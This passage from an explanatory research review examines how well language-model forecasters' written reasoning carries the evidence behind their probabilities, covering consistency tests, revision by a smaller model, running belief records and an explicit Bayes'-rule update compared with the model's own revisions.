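Some incoherence is random, however. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 with search on sets of probabilities that should add up to 100%. Averaging ten runs reduced the squared violations of that rule by about 42%. Averaging ten independent runs removes nine-tenths of any random part, so nearly half of the original squared violations were probably random.

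The same study trained a smaller model to revise groups of related forecasts after reading GPT-5.1's reasoning and the evidence it had gathered. The revisions reduced inconsistencies by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. When the smaller model saw only the questions and probabilities, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. The written material therefore contained useful information that the original probabilities had not fully captured, which is a sign that a forecast can differ from what the accompanying text supports.

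### When the text has to carry the evidence

The Eternis models received all their articles at once, so they could reach a forecast before writing anything. A research agent gathers its evidence over many steps, so its forecast may depend more on what it writes along the way. Murphy tested this with the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, the system that keeps a running record.

On market questions, the written record of beliefs helped Gemini 3.1 Pro but not GPT-5.4. It also improved Gemini 3 Flash's score on the Brier Index by 4.1 points. On dataset questions, it made little difference to any of the three models. A written record can therefore improve forecasts, but some models seem to forecast just as well without one.

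In one of Murphy's examples, the question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the agent's probability fell from 50% to 5% after the first search, then rose to 65% when it found that the president had ordered the change. It stayed there for seven steps. In its final reasoning, without a new search result, the agent concluded that the site's maps were fixed images that people seldom update, and it submitted 28%. The name did not appear in time. The average of the five runs was 57%, so the other four mostly missed this point. The late change seems to have come from the written reasoning, although a single run can't rule out chance.

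Murphy also replaced the model's own revisions with an explicit form of Bayes' rule. For each search result, a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the text would be if the answer were yes, and then if it were no. The log-odds of the forecast changed by

α × ln[(yes rating + 0.5) / (no rating + 0.5)],

where α reduces the weight of evidence that overlaps with earlier results. With ratings of 8 and 4 and an α of 0.35, a forecast of 50% rises to about 56%.

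On 80 questions with the same evidence, the model's own revisions scored 70.4 on the Brier Index, compared with 65.7 for the best version of the Bayes' rule calculation and 63.1 for the starting probabilities. The model's revisions were more accurate, but how it made them is harder for a reader to check than an explicit calculation. This doesn't show that Bayes' rule is a bad way to forecast, because the ratings used in the calculation may have been poor.

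The clearest evidence that written text can preserve the information needed for a forecast comes from a version of the system that discards its history. At each step, the model gets only the original question, its latest written record and the newest search result, so earlier searches can affect the final forecast only through that record. On the 92 questions with complete results, this version scored 75.1, compared with 72.7 for the version with the full history, a difference that could be due to chance. The record includes the current probability as well as the evidence, so the next forecast may depend largely on that number. Researchers could test this by changing one piece of evidence in the record, keeping the probability the same, and checking whether the next forecast changes.
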